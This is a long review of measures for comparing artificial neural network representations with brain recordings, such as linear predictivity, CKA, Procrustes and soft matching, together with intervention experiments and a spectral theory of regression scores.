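Suppose system X has two units with uncorrelated responses $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and system Y has units with responses $a$ and $0.1b$. Regression without noise predicts either system perfectly from the other, since it only has to multiply or divide by ten. For CKA, take the variance as 1:

$$CKA = \frac{1 + 0.1^2}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{1 + 0.1^4}} \approx 0.71$$

For Procrustes, the singular values after scaling sum to $1.1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{1.01}) \approx 0.774$. The distance is then about 0.67, and one minus the distance is about 0.33.

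The table also includes a system whose units respond as $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, which is X with its axes rotated by 45 degrees and one of them flipped.

| Measure | What it ignores | X against $(a,\ 0.1b)$ | X against the turned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, either direction | Any invertible linear map of the predictor | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either system | 1 | 1 |
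| Linear CKA, centred RSA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes, as $1-d$ | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.33 | 1 |
| Soft matching correlation | Order of units, strength of each unit | 1 | 0.71 |

The scores 0.33 and 0.71 are on different scales, so the first doesn't mean half as similar as the second. For completely unrelated systems, CKA is 0 and $1-d$ is about −0.41. The last row also shows that the measures can't be ranked in a single order of strictness, because the soft matching correlation misses the change of scale that CKA detects.

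Linear predictivity is slightly less permissive in practice than the first row suggests, because researchers fit it with a ridge penalty, which mostly shrinks the contribution of small directions such as $0.1b$. But a penalty strong enough to halve the contribution of $0.1b$ would keep 99% of the contribution of $a$, and predictions for a neuron that responds as $a+b$ would still correlate with its responses at 0.95.

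### Why the size of a direction might matter

A good argument for ignoring scale is that if an invertible linear map scrambles one layer of a network, adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the change and keep the output exactly the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* but still reject invariance to all such maps, for two reasons.

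They first prove that any measure with this invariance gives two layers the same score against any third system, provided each layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli and its responses are not degenerate. This applies to a layer with a million activations tested on a benchmark of a few thousand images. The theorem does not apply to linear predictivity, but only because the penalty and the held-out images make the score depend on scale, which breaks the invariance.

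The other reason is that gradient descent, the standard training method, makes faster progress along directions of large variance. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, so scale is a property that separately trained networks share. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) includes a further example. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales a network's units, is an invertible linear map, yet it changes how the network behaves.

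Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give scale a more concrete meaning by asking what a later area could read out. Take a target $z$ with one number per stimulus, for example +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. For each system, find the readout weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{M} z^\top X w - \frac12\, w^\top G\, w$$

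where $M$ is the number of stimuli and $G$ sets the cost of a readout. Then take the dot product of the two systems' readouts, average it over many targets, and normalise. If strong weights are costly ($G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix), the result is exactly linear CKA. If only a strongly active output is costly ($G$ is the covariance of the responses), the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. A mixture of the two costs corresponds to ridge regression.

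In the worked example, the readout of $b$ from system X returns $b$ at full strength, but the readout from system Y returns only $0.01b$. Y's unit responds a tenth as strongly, which also makes its covariance with the target, and therefore its readout weight, a tenth as large. Summing the agreement over the targets $a$ and $b$ gives $1 + 0.01$, the numerator of CKA. So CKA and CCA both measure agreement between linear readouts, but only CKA penalizes readouts that need large weights. This penalty is relevant to brains because strong synapses probably take more resources, and because noise more easily obscures a faint signal.

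Harvey and colleagues also relate this to the Procrustes distance. When both systems are normalised suitably, the average squared difference $D^2$ between their readouts obeys

$$\frac{d^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4d^2 - d^4}{R}$$

where $d$ is the Procrustes distance and $R$ counts how many dimensions the difference between the two systems' dot-product tables is spread over. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts. The reverse holds only when $R$ is small: systems that differ slightly in very many dimensions can be far apart in shape and still give nearly the same answers on the average task.

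The argument's weak point is its reliance on average agreement. The exact correspondence with CKA assumes that targets vary independently from one stimulus to the next, so two photographs of the same dog are as likely to need opposite answers as photographs of a dog and a lorry. Hardly any task an animal performs is like that, and two systems can agree on average while disagreeing about the one distinction the animal uses. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the targets on which two systems agree most and least, which could be used to look for such cases.

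*Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2025) goes on to use more realistic targets, the responses of one person's V4 voxels to 1,000 photographs. For 56 trained and untrained networks and four people, it computes how similarly each pair of systems supports linear readout of those responses. Ordinary linear predictivity would give only a ranking of the networks. The pairwise comparison also shows that the networks cluster by architecture, and CKA gives similar clusters.

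### Carrying information and organising it

Williams writes in The Transmitter that a high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means the two organise that information in the same way. He thinks the scores answer different questions, neither of them wrong, and recommends reporting several measures. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes the first idea to its limit and counts two systems as similar whenever each contains everything the other contains about the stimulus, in whatever form. By that definition, raw pixels and any scrambled but recoverable version of them are the same representation. Linear predictivity falls between the two ideas because it requires information in a form that weighted sums can reach, but little else.

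Regression scores also depend on which system is used to predict the other. If a large network contains both $a$ and $b$, while one brain area contains only $a$ and another only $b$, the network predicts both areas perfectly, even though each area carries no information about the other. Under a proper distance, two systems that are each close to a third cannot be far from each other. Procrustes and soft matching distances satisfy this rule, so researchers can use them to draw meaningful maps of many systems at once, as well as to rank systems against one brain.

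If CKA is exactly 1, the two dot-product tables are proportional, so a rotation and a uniform scaling turn one system into the other. Regression can find this map because it is linear. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that near-perfect linear CKA also implies a close Procrustes alignment and hence a high ridge regression score. A high regression score does not imply high CKA, as the worked example shows.

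The guarantee holds only for variance summed over all units. If one system has responses $a$ and $0.1b$ and another has $a$ and $0.1c$, where $c$ is unrelated to $b$, their CKA is 0.9999, yet a regression predicts one unit perfectly and the other not at all. Scores that count every neuron equally, as Brain-Score's do, would reflect that failure. CKA would not, because strict measures are mainly sensitive to the directions with the largest variance.

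### Matching single units

Khosla and Williams argue that a similarity measure should not allow even a rotation. The first layer of AlexNet contains many units that detect edges at particular angles, much like neurons in V1. When they rotated that layer's filters at random, almost all the edge detectors disappeared, yet CKA, CCA and Procrustes treat the original and rotated versions as identical. There is also reason to expect individual units to matter because of how networks compute. A network applies its nonlinearity (usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) to each unit separately, so rotating the axes before that step changes the output.

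If a network's axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not affect how well its units match another network's. Khosla and Williams tested this with image classifiers that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training images. In every comparison, the soft matching score fell steadily as they rotated one network away from its original axes, in both early and late layers. The match between the original axes was far from perfect but better than chance.

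Khosla and Williams then compared four object classifiers, two convolutional and two based on transformers, with fMRI responses from four people who had each seen 1,000 images three times. Linear predictivity ranked the networks similarly for the ventral, lateral and parietal streams of visual cortex, although neuroscientists closely associate only the ventral stream with recognising objects. Soft matching, the stricter measure, favoured the convolutional networks in the ventral stream, and all four networks matched that stream better than the other two. Khosla and Williams consider this the more sensible result. It gives soft matching some support, but agreement with prior expectations is weak evidence when those expectations are part of what is being tested.

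### Only the maps that animals need

Imran Thobani, Dan Yamins and colleagues propose using comparisons between animals to set how strict a measure should be. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, they allow a model to be matched to a brain only through the maps needed to match one animal's brain to another's, which they call the inter-animal transform class. Because two animals' brains can each be used to predict the other, the model and the brain must also predict each other.

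Nobody can search through all possible sets of functions, so they compared a handful of candidates. A good candidate predicts the same area well across individuals and also keeps different areas apart. They combined these in a specificity score,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different individuals and $b$ the average dissimilarity to other areas.

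Their first population consisted of copies of one network trained from different starting weights. Just before each nonlinearity, the copies' responses were almost linear transformations of one another. This relationship was much weaker just after the nonlinearity, but recovered in the next layer. This suggested a map that undoes the nonlinearity, applies a linear transformation, and then applies the nonlinearity again. The map predicted one copy's responses from another's substantially better than plain linear regression did, and it separated the layers better. A flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns to make the same prediction, improved little on this map.

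An approximate version of this map also beat linear regression on recordings from 31 mice. In human fMRI it made no noticeable difference, perhaps because each voxel pools too many cells, and ridge regression did best. Soft matching did worse than ridge regression on both prediction and specificity in all three populations, which conflicts with the expectation that stricter measures discriminate better.

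Part of this result follows from how specificity is scored. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity, a method that gives similarities of 0.8 for the same area and 0.7 for other areas has a specificity of 0.33, while one that gives 0.2 and 0.1 has a specificity of 0.11, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases. Regression can also average out noise over many voxels, which a unit-by-unit match cannot do. Telling V1 from V4 is also a different task from telling a good model of V4 from a bad one.

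Requiring prediction in both directions helped more to separate networks than tightening the map did. Thobani's team reran Khosla and Williams's fMRI comparison and found that ridge regression in both directions separated the four networks more strongly than soft matching did. They warn, however, that recording only a sample of the neurons may distort prediction from brain to model. The principle is still attractive because it bases the choice of map on measurement rather than taste. So far, the measurements support a map close to linear, with a correction for the nonlinearity where the recordings are fine enough to need one.

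Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure may hardly matter for good models. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map both before and after a layer's nonlinearity, then every unit whose nonlinearity the task requires must match a single unit in the other network. This is because each ReLU puts a kink in the response where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove or move that kink. The fraction of units that must match is at least $m/N$, where $N$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the number of nonlinear units the task requires. This fraction approaches 1 when the task is hard and the network has no more units than it needs.

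The theorem assumes an exact linear match. A second version allows small errors, but linear fits to recorded neurons leave large ones. We also don't know whether brains are economical in the sense the theorem requires, and Yamins and Nayebi list this as a question for future work.

### What strict measures punish

Measures that allow less fitting can also mislead, because some differences in geometry have nothing to do with what a system computes. Yamins and Nayebi's main example is duplication. Replacing unit $a$ with 100 copies that divide its outgoing weight among them, while keeping one copy of unit $b$, doesn't change what a network computes. But the new network's CKA with the original is 0.71, as in the worked example, because 100 copies of a unit affect the geometry as much as making it ten times stronger. An electrode array that happens to sit in a cluster of similar neurons would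 have the same effect, so a low score may reflect electrode placement.

Strong, high-dimensional noise can also lower CKA between representations that are otherwise identical. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how large this effect can be. With ten meaningful dimensions and 1,000 stimuli, CKA can fall to 0.1 or lower. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), citing earlier work, cautions that one can change CKA a lot while barely changing what a network does. It therefore uses CKA only to describe overall geometry.

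Even without duplicates or noise, different geometries can support the same computation. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a variant of CCA, but according to Harvey and colleagues, they solved the task with similar dynamics. Anyone interested in the algorithm would want a measure that grouped these networks together.

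### Matching geometry in different systems

Strict measures are supposed to prevent the opposite error, a high score for systems that work differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this error in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for half of the networks they added a training term that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

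| Compared with ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The measure in the last row treats each unit as a point, positioned by which stimuli drive it, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. The specialised networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit. Under heavy blur, they were 28.2% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks.

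Measures that are invariant to rotation can miss these differences because different ways of dividing the work among units can produce the same distances between stimuli. Soft matching compares the units directly, so it should be less prone to this problem. However, the difference in behaviour was small and digits are an easy task, so the experiment shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

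More troublingly, with some stimuli, two systems can respond to unrelated features of an image and still have matching geometries. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe this "mimic effect" in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. If objects with similar shapes in a test set also happen to have similar surfaces, a system that registers only shape and one that registers only shininess will produce similar distances between the objects. RSA compares only these distances, so it cannot show which feature produced them.

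Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated the effect with macaque IT recordings and the images from Majaj and colleagues' experiment. They added a small patch to each image, whose position indicated the object's category. They chose the positions so that categories far apart in IT's geometry had patches far apart on the screen. A network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the patch. Its RSA score with IT nevertheless equalled that of a network trained normally on ImageNet and the original images.

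They had to know IT's geometry to build this confound, so it is unlikely to arise by accident in that exact form. They reply that ordinary image sets contain milder versions, because dogs and cats are closer to each other in shape, colour and texture alike than either is to a ship. Regression is vulnerable to the same problem, since a feature only has to vary with a neuron's response over the test images. In this case, changing the images was enough to expose the mimic. Without the patch, the network classified at about chance and matched IT poorly.

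## The case for intervention over scores from passive recordings

Researchers calculate linear predictivity and its stricter alternatives from the same kind of data, the responses of a person or monkey to a fixed set of images. Some think that no score based on such data can show that a network works the way a brain does. They want researchers to intervene by changing an image, the firing of some neurons or part of a network, and then check whether the model predicts the result.

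### Features that vary together

In a 2023 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a high score does not show which features a network shares with the brain, because many features vary together in natural photographs. They would rather judge models on the experiments psychologists use, which vary one feature and keep the rest constant. They argue that networks trained on photographs explain almost none of the results of such experiments.

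Testing a regression on held-out images does not separate these features if those images contain the same correlations as the training set. Brain-Score's IT images show objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, which removes one correlation, but part of a network's score could still come from matching IT's responses to the backgrounds.

DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others replied in the same journal. They objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, repeated the argument against building a separate model for each phenomenon, and described plans to add new comparisons with people to Brain-Score. This defence again relies on other tests to rule out poor models that get high neural scores.

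A related criticism builds on the earlier point about line tilt in V1, that a brain area may carry information the brain never uses. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle argue in *Representation with a capital ‘R’* that a comparison of two systems should cover how each uses its information, which requires disrupting the systems.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle compared two linear fits that predict one person's average response in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, from the same layer of AlexNet. One fit uses ridge regression, while the other allows only positive weights and sets most of them to zero. The two predict responses to 1,000 held-out images about equally well. For each fit, the researchers switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell on each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The two sets of accuracy drops correlated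 at only 0.149. The worst-affected categories for the sparse positive fit included some whose photographs often show faces, such as trombones, while those for ridge regression included container ships and poles.

The experiment shows that two maps can predict equally well and still disagree about which units matter, even with the same network and brain data. We can't tell from it which map is right, because nobody disrupted the person's brain. A defender could reply that ridge weights were never meant to identify important units. Ivanova and colleagues recommend sparse weights for that purpose.

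### The grid-cell dispute

The best-known example of a high score for a questionable model comes from research on navigation. The medial entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals keep track of where they are, contains grid cells. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a regular hexagonal pattern. According to one theory, such cells arise naturally in any system that learns path integration, which means working out its position by adding up its own movements.

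In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021), Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues compared networks trained on this task with recordings of 620 cells in 12 mice searching for food in a one-metre arena. They fitted regularised linear regressions on a random 20% of positions and tested them on the other 80%. The best network came close to the noise ceiling.

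Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the theory behind these networks in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, and continued the argument with other colleagues in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). Across both papers, they trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells. Most of those that did had learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at a single location and had been given a particular response shape by the researchers. That shape did not improve path integration, and its settings determined the spacing of the grid. Networks of this kind develop only one group of grid cells, whereas animals have several groups with different spacings.

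So a network could score close to the ceiling and still lack a basic property of the circuit. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, describe the wider problem as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted predictivity as a stand-in, and then selected networks that scored well on it. They also think these networks may score well mainly because their activations vary in many directions, which gives a regression more dimensions to use in fitting the brain data.

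Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli, Yamins and others, who had developed the path-integration theory, published a reply. They said that their mathematical account already specified which training targets should produce grids, and that the result did not depend on fine-tuning. As evidence, they showed that grids appeared when the simulated place cells were between 11 and 13 centimetres wide. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this range was narrow. They tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks as large as those in the reply, and grids still appeared at some widths but not at others.

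Nayebi and colleagues had their own reasons to value the networks. Most cells in the region are not grid cells, but they respond as consistently across mice as grid cells do, and a model built around grid cells predicted them poorly. The best network also matched the mice most closely in how grid-like its units were overall, and it generalised best to new conditions, including recordings from mice running along a four-metre track.

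Much of this dispute concerns where grid cells come from. A network could respond like the adult brain even if its training was nothing like an animal's development, so the artificial training targets don't by themselves discredit the score. But the missing grid spacings are a defect in the trained network itself, which a score near the ceiling did not reveal.

### Equal prediction, unequal control

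The strongest evidence for intervention comes from Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They compared a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that had ordinary training with one that had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small pixel changes chosen to make it misclassify them.

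The team recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted linear encoding models to responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two networks had nearly identical $R^2$ on held-out photographs. For the five most reliable sites in each monkey, they then took ten new photographs and altered each one in 11 steps, from an image that should suppress the site's firing to one that should increase it. They made a separate set of alterations for each network, using the gradient of its predicted response. The monkeys saw the images the next day.

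Firing followed the intended steps much more closely for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one. The average correlation was 0.855 against 0.470 in the first monkey, and 0.711 against 0.308 in the second. Correlation ignores scale, so this is a fairly lenient test, but the standard network still did poorly.

The adversarially trained network's alterations emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's mostly changed textures such as hair and fur. The team also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted high firing and the other predicted low firing. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing fell in response to images designed to raise the standard network's prediction and lower the other's. The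 features used only by the standard network therefore seem to have been worse than uninformative about what drives these neurons.

Ten sites and two networks are a small sample. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger study of the same kind, which used ten networks and recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques. All the networks but AlexNet predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well, yet their altered images differed a great deal. Adversarially trained networks again gave the best control, among both ResNets and vision transformers.

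These results count against testing only on natural photographs, but not against linear maps, which the successful models also used. Better control also doesn't prove that a network has the brain's mechanism, since adversarial training could produce features that suit IT neurons through a process unrelated to how brains develop. The philosophers Grujičić and Illari treat causal explanation, prediction and control as separate goals when they assess similarity measures.

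### Why a good predictor can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on how regression weights behave. Suppose a neuron's response is $w^\top x$, where $x$ lists an image's features, and a regression estimates the weights as $\hat w$. The average squared error of its predictions on natural images is then

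$$\sum_k v_k\,(\hat w_k - w_k)^2$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of natural images along direction $k$. If images hardly vary along some direction, even a large mistake in its weight adds little to the error. But an algorithm that designs images to drive the neuron moves along $\hat w$ itself, so it follows that mistake at full size.

Take a neuron that responds only to a coarse feature with variance 1, and suppose the regression wrongly gives a weight of 3 to a fine feature with variance 0.01:

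| | Neuron | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the coarse feature | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the fine feature | 0 | 3 |
| Change after a step of length 1 along the fitted weights | 0.32 | 3.16 |

Over natural images, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's response at 0.96. But the designed image produces only a tenth of the predicted change, because most of the step goes into the fine feature, which ends up more than nine standard deviations from its usual value. The neuron's response still rises in proportion to the step in this simple example, but noise in a real recording would easily hide such a weak effect and lower the correlation.

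Ridge regression might seem to prevent this, since its penalty shrinks weights along directions of small variance. It does so only in part. If the training images have total squared size $\lambda$ along a direction, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the neuron's responses produces an error in the weight with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{(\lambda+\alpha)^2}$$

These errors are largest when $\lambda = \alpha$, in directions with just enough variance that the penalty doesn't suppress them. Researchers who choose $\alpha$ for the best predictions on natural images have little reason to remove the errors.

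The theory fits two other observations that Wang and colleagues report. Networks that fail at control tend to add fine detail to images, and fine detail accounts for little of the variance in natural images. Some of these networks can still predict which images made by other networks will work. This is possible because, as in the example above, the fitted model predicts the neuron's response correctly if a better model changes only the coarse feature. A high score can therefore mean that a model is good at judging images that vary in natural ways, even if it is bad at designing images.

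The account is greatly simplified, since real networks compute their features nonlinearly from pixels. A direct test would be to restrict the standard network's image changes to natural kinds of variation and see whether its control improves.

### Successful control with linear maps

Some interventions support linear prediction. Bashivan's team drove V4 neurons with images designed from encoding models, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the approach to people. Images designed from encoding models of fMRI data increased responses in the targeted brain regions, including when the design used predictions averaged over four people.

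Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding experiment in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They tried to raise activity at chosen IT sites without affecting neighbouring sites. To do this, they fitted a linear map from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to about ten sites at a time, using 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, and adjusted the network itself only slightly. They then designed small changes to new photographs. In three single-site examples, these changes raised activity at the target by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while the full range of responses to ordinary photographs is about 4 standard deviations.

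In experiments with more complicated target patterns, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations. Across the whole study, the intended change was on average 2.6 times as large as the unintended change. The model largely predicted which patterns would be easier to produce, but it overestimated how large and how precise the effects would be.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested how much of the shortfall the fitted map could cause. They replaced the monkey with units taken from the network itself, so the network had exactly the right features. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. This suggests that errors in the regression weights alone can spoil control, but it does not rule out that a mismatch between the network and IT also contributes.

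McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing fMRI data from face, body and scene areas to fit models based on 14 networks and on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The models predicted responses about equally well. But targeted changes to an image, too small for people to notice, could push a standard model's prediction far outside its normal range, while random noise of the same size had little effect. These targeted changes revealed brain-like local coding axes in the adversarially trained models but not in the standard ones.

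McNeal and Ratan Murty take the models' sensitivity to changes people can't see as a sign that the models are unlike the brain. They assume that such changes should hardly affect the brain's responses. Gaziv and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because they found that nearly invisible changes moved IT activity in monkeys by several standard deviations. Sensitivity alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a model.

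A better reason is that the standard models were sensitive to different changes. An alteration that strongly affected one model usually had little effect on the others, and the directions to which two models were most sensitive were almost unrelated, so the models can't all be right about what would drive the same voxels. Alterations made with adversarially trained networks transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger alterations with these networks, the changes made sense for the brain area being modelled. For the face area, they made part of an image look more like a face or less like one. Nobody has yet shown these images to people in a scanner, so the study measures how much the models disagree but doesn't show which is closest to the brain.

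### From neurons to decisions

Researchers can use a model to control neurons well without learning much about behaviour. Gaziv and colleagues did not give their monkeys a recognition task. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to much the same percept, since image changes that were hard to see had strong effects on IT. If so, some of the IT activity that a network must predict to get a high score may not affect what an animal does.

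In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022), Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love mapped activity recorded from a brain area into a layer of an image-classifying network, replaced the layer's own activity with the mapped activity, and let the rest of the network run. If the layer corresponds to that brain area, the network should still recognise the object that the subject saw.

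When Sexton and Love substituted brain activity into a network's layers, it drove correct decisions, so a map between the two systems can preserve information useful for recognition. Across three datasets, all the ventral stream areas they tested worked best when substituted into later layers, whereas ordinary prediction scores tend to match early areas with early layers. They conclude that those scores partly reflect shared activity that does not matter for the task.

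Their test is biased towards late layers. The categories are almost fully separated in a late layer, so a map into it only has to extract the category from the brain data, much as an ordinary classifier would. A map into an early layer has to reconstruct far more detail from noisy recordings. The test also rewards correct answers, which a network could give without reproducing any of the subject's mistakes.

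Joel Dapello and colleagues instead intervened on the network. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2023), they trained networks to become more similar to recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex while still classifying images. They checked the similarity on animals whose data they had not used in training. Networks that became more like IT also agreed more with people on individual images and were harder to fool with adversarial changes. The gains carried over to images with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of objects that were missing from the IT training data.

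This is some of the best evidence that similarity to IT matters for behaviour, because the researchers changed the similarity directly instead of only comparing networks that also differed in many other ways. It supports linear predictivity only indirectly, because the training objective was based on CKA, which does not allow features to be reweighted as freely as regression does. Raising a network's regression score might not have the same effect, especially if the score can rise through features that play no part in the network's decisions.

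Electrical stimulation comes closest to a causal test in the animal. In *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used networks to decide where to stimulate IT in two macaques to bias their choices between two images. The networks were topographic, meaning their units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex where neighbours respond alike. They used linear predictivity to select the best combinations of network and implanted electrode array. They then slid a simulated array across the sheet until its responses matched those of the real one, site by site. Finally, they simulated the current in the network to predict which sites and image sequences would shift choices most.

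| | Correlation between predicted and measured shifts | Overall shift in the monkeys' choices |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, monkey 1 | 0.58 | Not significant |
| First experiment, monkey 2 | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Second experiment, monkey 1 | 0.09 | Significant ($p = 0.043$) |

The first experiment suggests that the networks carried some information about behaviour, because sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects. In the second, stimulation pushed choices in the intended direction, but the predictions for individual sites were no longer useful. The researchers could not repeat this experiment in the second monkey because the signal from its electrodes had deteriorated. They also had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and images, so it is unclear how much the networks' guidance contributed to the overall shift.

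Even a clearer success would provide little evidence about linear predictivity itself, because the experiment used it only to choose networks and arrays at the start. Testing whether the score helps to predict behaviour would require running the same experiment with low-scoring networks too, to see whether their predictions were worse.

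## What pushes the score up or down

A network can get a high linear predictivity score because it represents images much as the brain does, or because its activations happen to suit a regression. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that many networks score highly for the second reason. Canatar and colleagues worked out which mathematical properties of a network determine how well ridge regression predicts neural responses from it, which provides a way to separate the two explanations.

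### Eigenvalues and alignment

Take the activations $X$ and neural responses $Y$ for the same $P$ images. Principal components analysis breaks the activations down into patterns across images:

$$\frac{1}{P} XX^\top v_i = \lambda_i v_i$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern with one number per image, which might be high for faces and low for vehicles. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much the network's activations vary according to that pattern. When the eigenvalues fall off steeply, a few patterns account for nearly all of the variation over these images.

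The other ingredient is alignment, the share of the neural variance that follows each pattern:

$$W_i = \frac{\lVert Y^\top v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

These shares add up to 1. They depend on which patterns the network has but not on how strong the patterns are, so the eigenvalues and the alignment can vary independently.

After fitting on $p$ images, the expected error is

$$E_g(p) = \sum_i W_i E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}\right)^2$$

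$E_g$ is the squared prediction error as a fraction of the total squared response, so 0 is perfect. The fraction in brackets is the part of pattern $i$ that the regression fails to recover. It is small when the network expresses the pattern strongly or when there are many training images. The remaining two quantities are

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

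$\kappa$ is an effective penalty that exceeds the ridge penalty $\alpha$, because patterns too weak to estimate from $p$ images act as an additional penalty. Canatar and colleagues could therefore set $\alpha$ almost to zero without the regression failing. $\gamma$ accounts for the random choice of training images.

### The same spectrum with different alignment

Suppose a network's activations follow only two patterns, a strong one with eigenvalue 0.1 and a weak one with eigenvalue 0.001, and a researcher fits the regression on 100 images with a ridge penalty of 0.99. Then $\kappa$ is 1, since $0.99 + 0.1/11 + 0.001/1.1 = 1$. The regression misses 1/11 of the strong pattern and 10/11 of the weak one. Squaring these fractions and applying the small correction for $\gamma$ gives an $E_i$ of 0.008 for the strong pattern and 0.83 for the weak one.

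The total error is about 0.09 if 90% of the neural variance follows the strong pattern, and about 0.75 if 90% follows the weak one. The network's eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the alignment.

For comparison, the table includes a second network with the same total variance, split evenly between the two patterns.

| Neural variance on the first pattern | Steep spectrum, 100 images | Even spectrum, 100 images | Steep spectrum, 1,000 images | Even spectrum, 1,000 images |
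|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.751 | 0.028 | 0.223 | 0.0004 |

The even network predicts well however the neural variance is split between these two patterns. The steep network predicts better than the even one only when almost all of the variance falls on its strong pattern. Both networks contain all the information needed to predict the brain, so both would predict it perfectly given enough noise-free images.

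### Testing the theory on real networks

Canatar and colleagues compared the errors calculated from the formula with those measured in regressions from 516 layers of 32 networks, fitted on 60% of the images. The two agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

Computing $W_i$ requires the neural responses to all the images, so the formula can explain a score but can't replace the recordings. It also leaves out noise in the neural responses. Its predictions matched measured scores less closely as the share of images used for training rose, because a finite set of images gives poor estimates of the smallest eigenvalues. Brain-Score trains on 90% of its images, a share at which the formula is less accurate.

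The theory's main use is to explain why one network predicts better than another. Canatar and colleagues paired the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment of another and calculated the error each combination would produce. For IT, they used a trained ResNet-50 and an untrained one with random weights. The untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster, but this had little effect on the error, which was low whenever the combination used the trained network's alignment.

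This is good evidence that training makes a network's patterns more like those in IT, and that the improvement in its score doesn't come only from giving the regression more directions to use. It doesn't show that the network computes those patterns the way the brain does.

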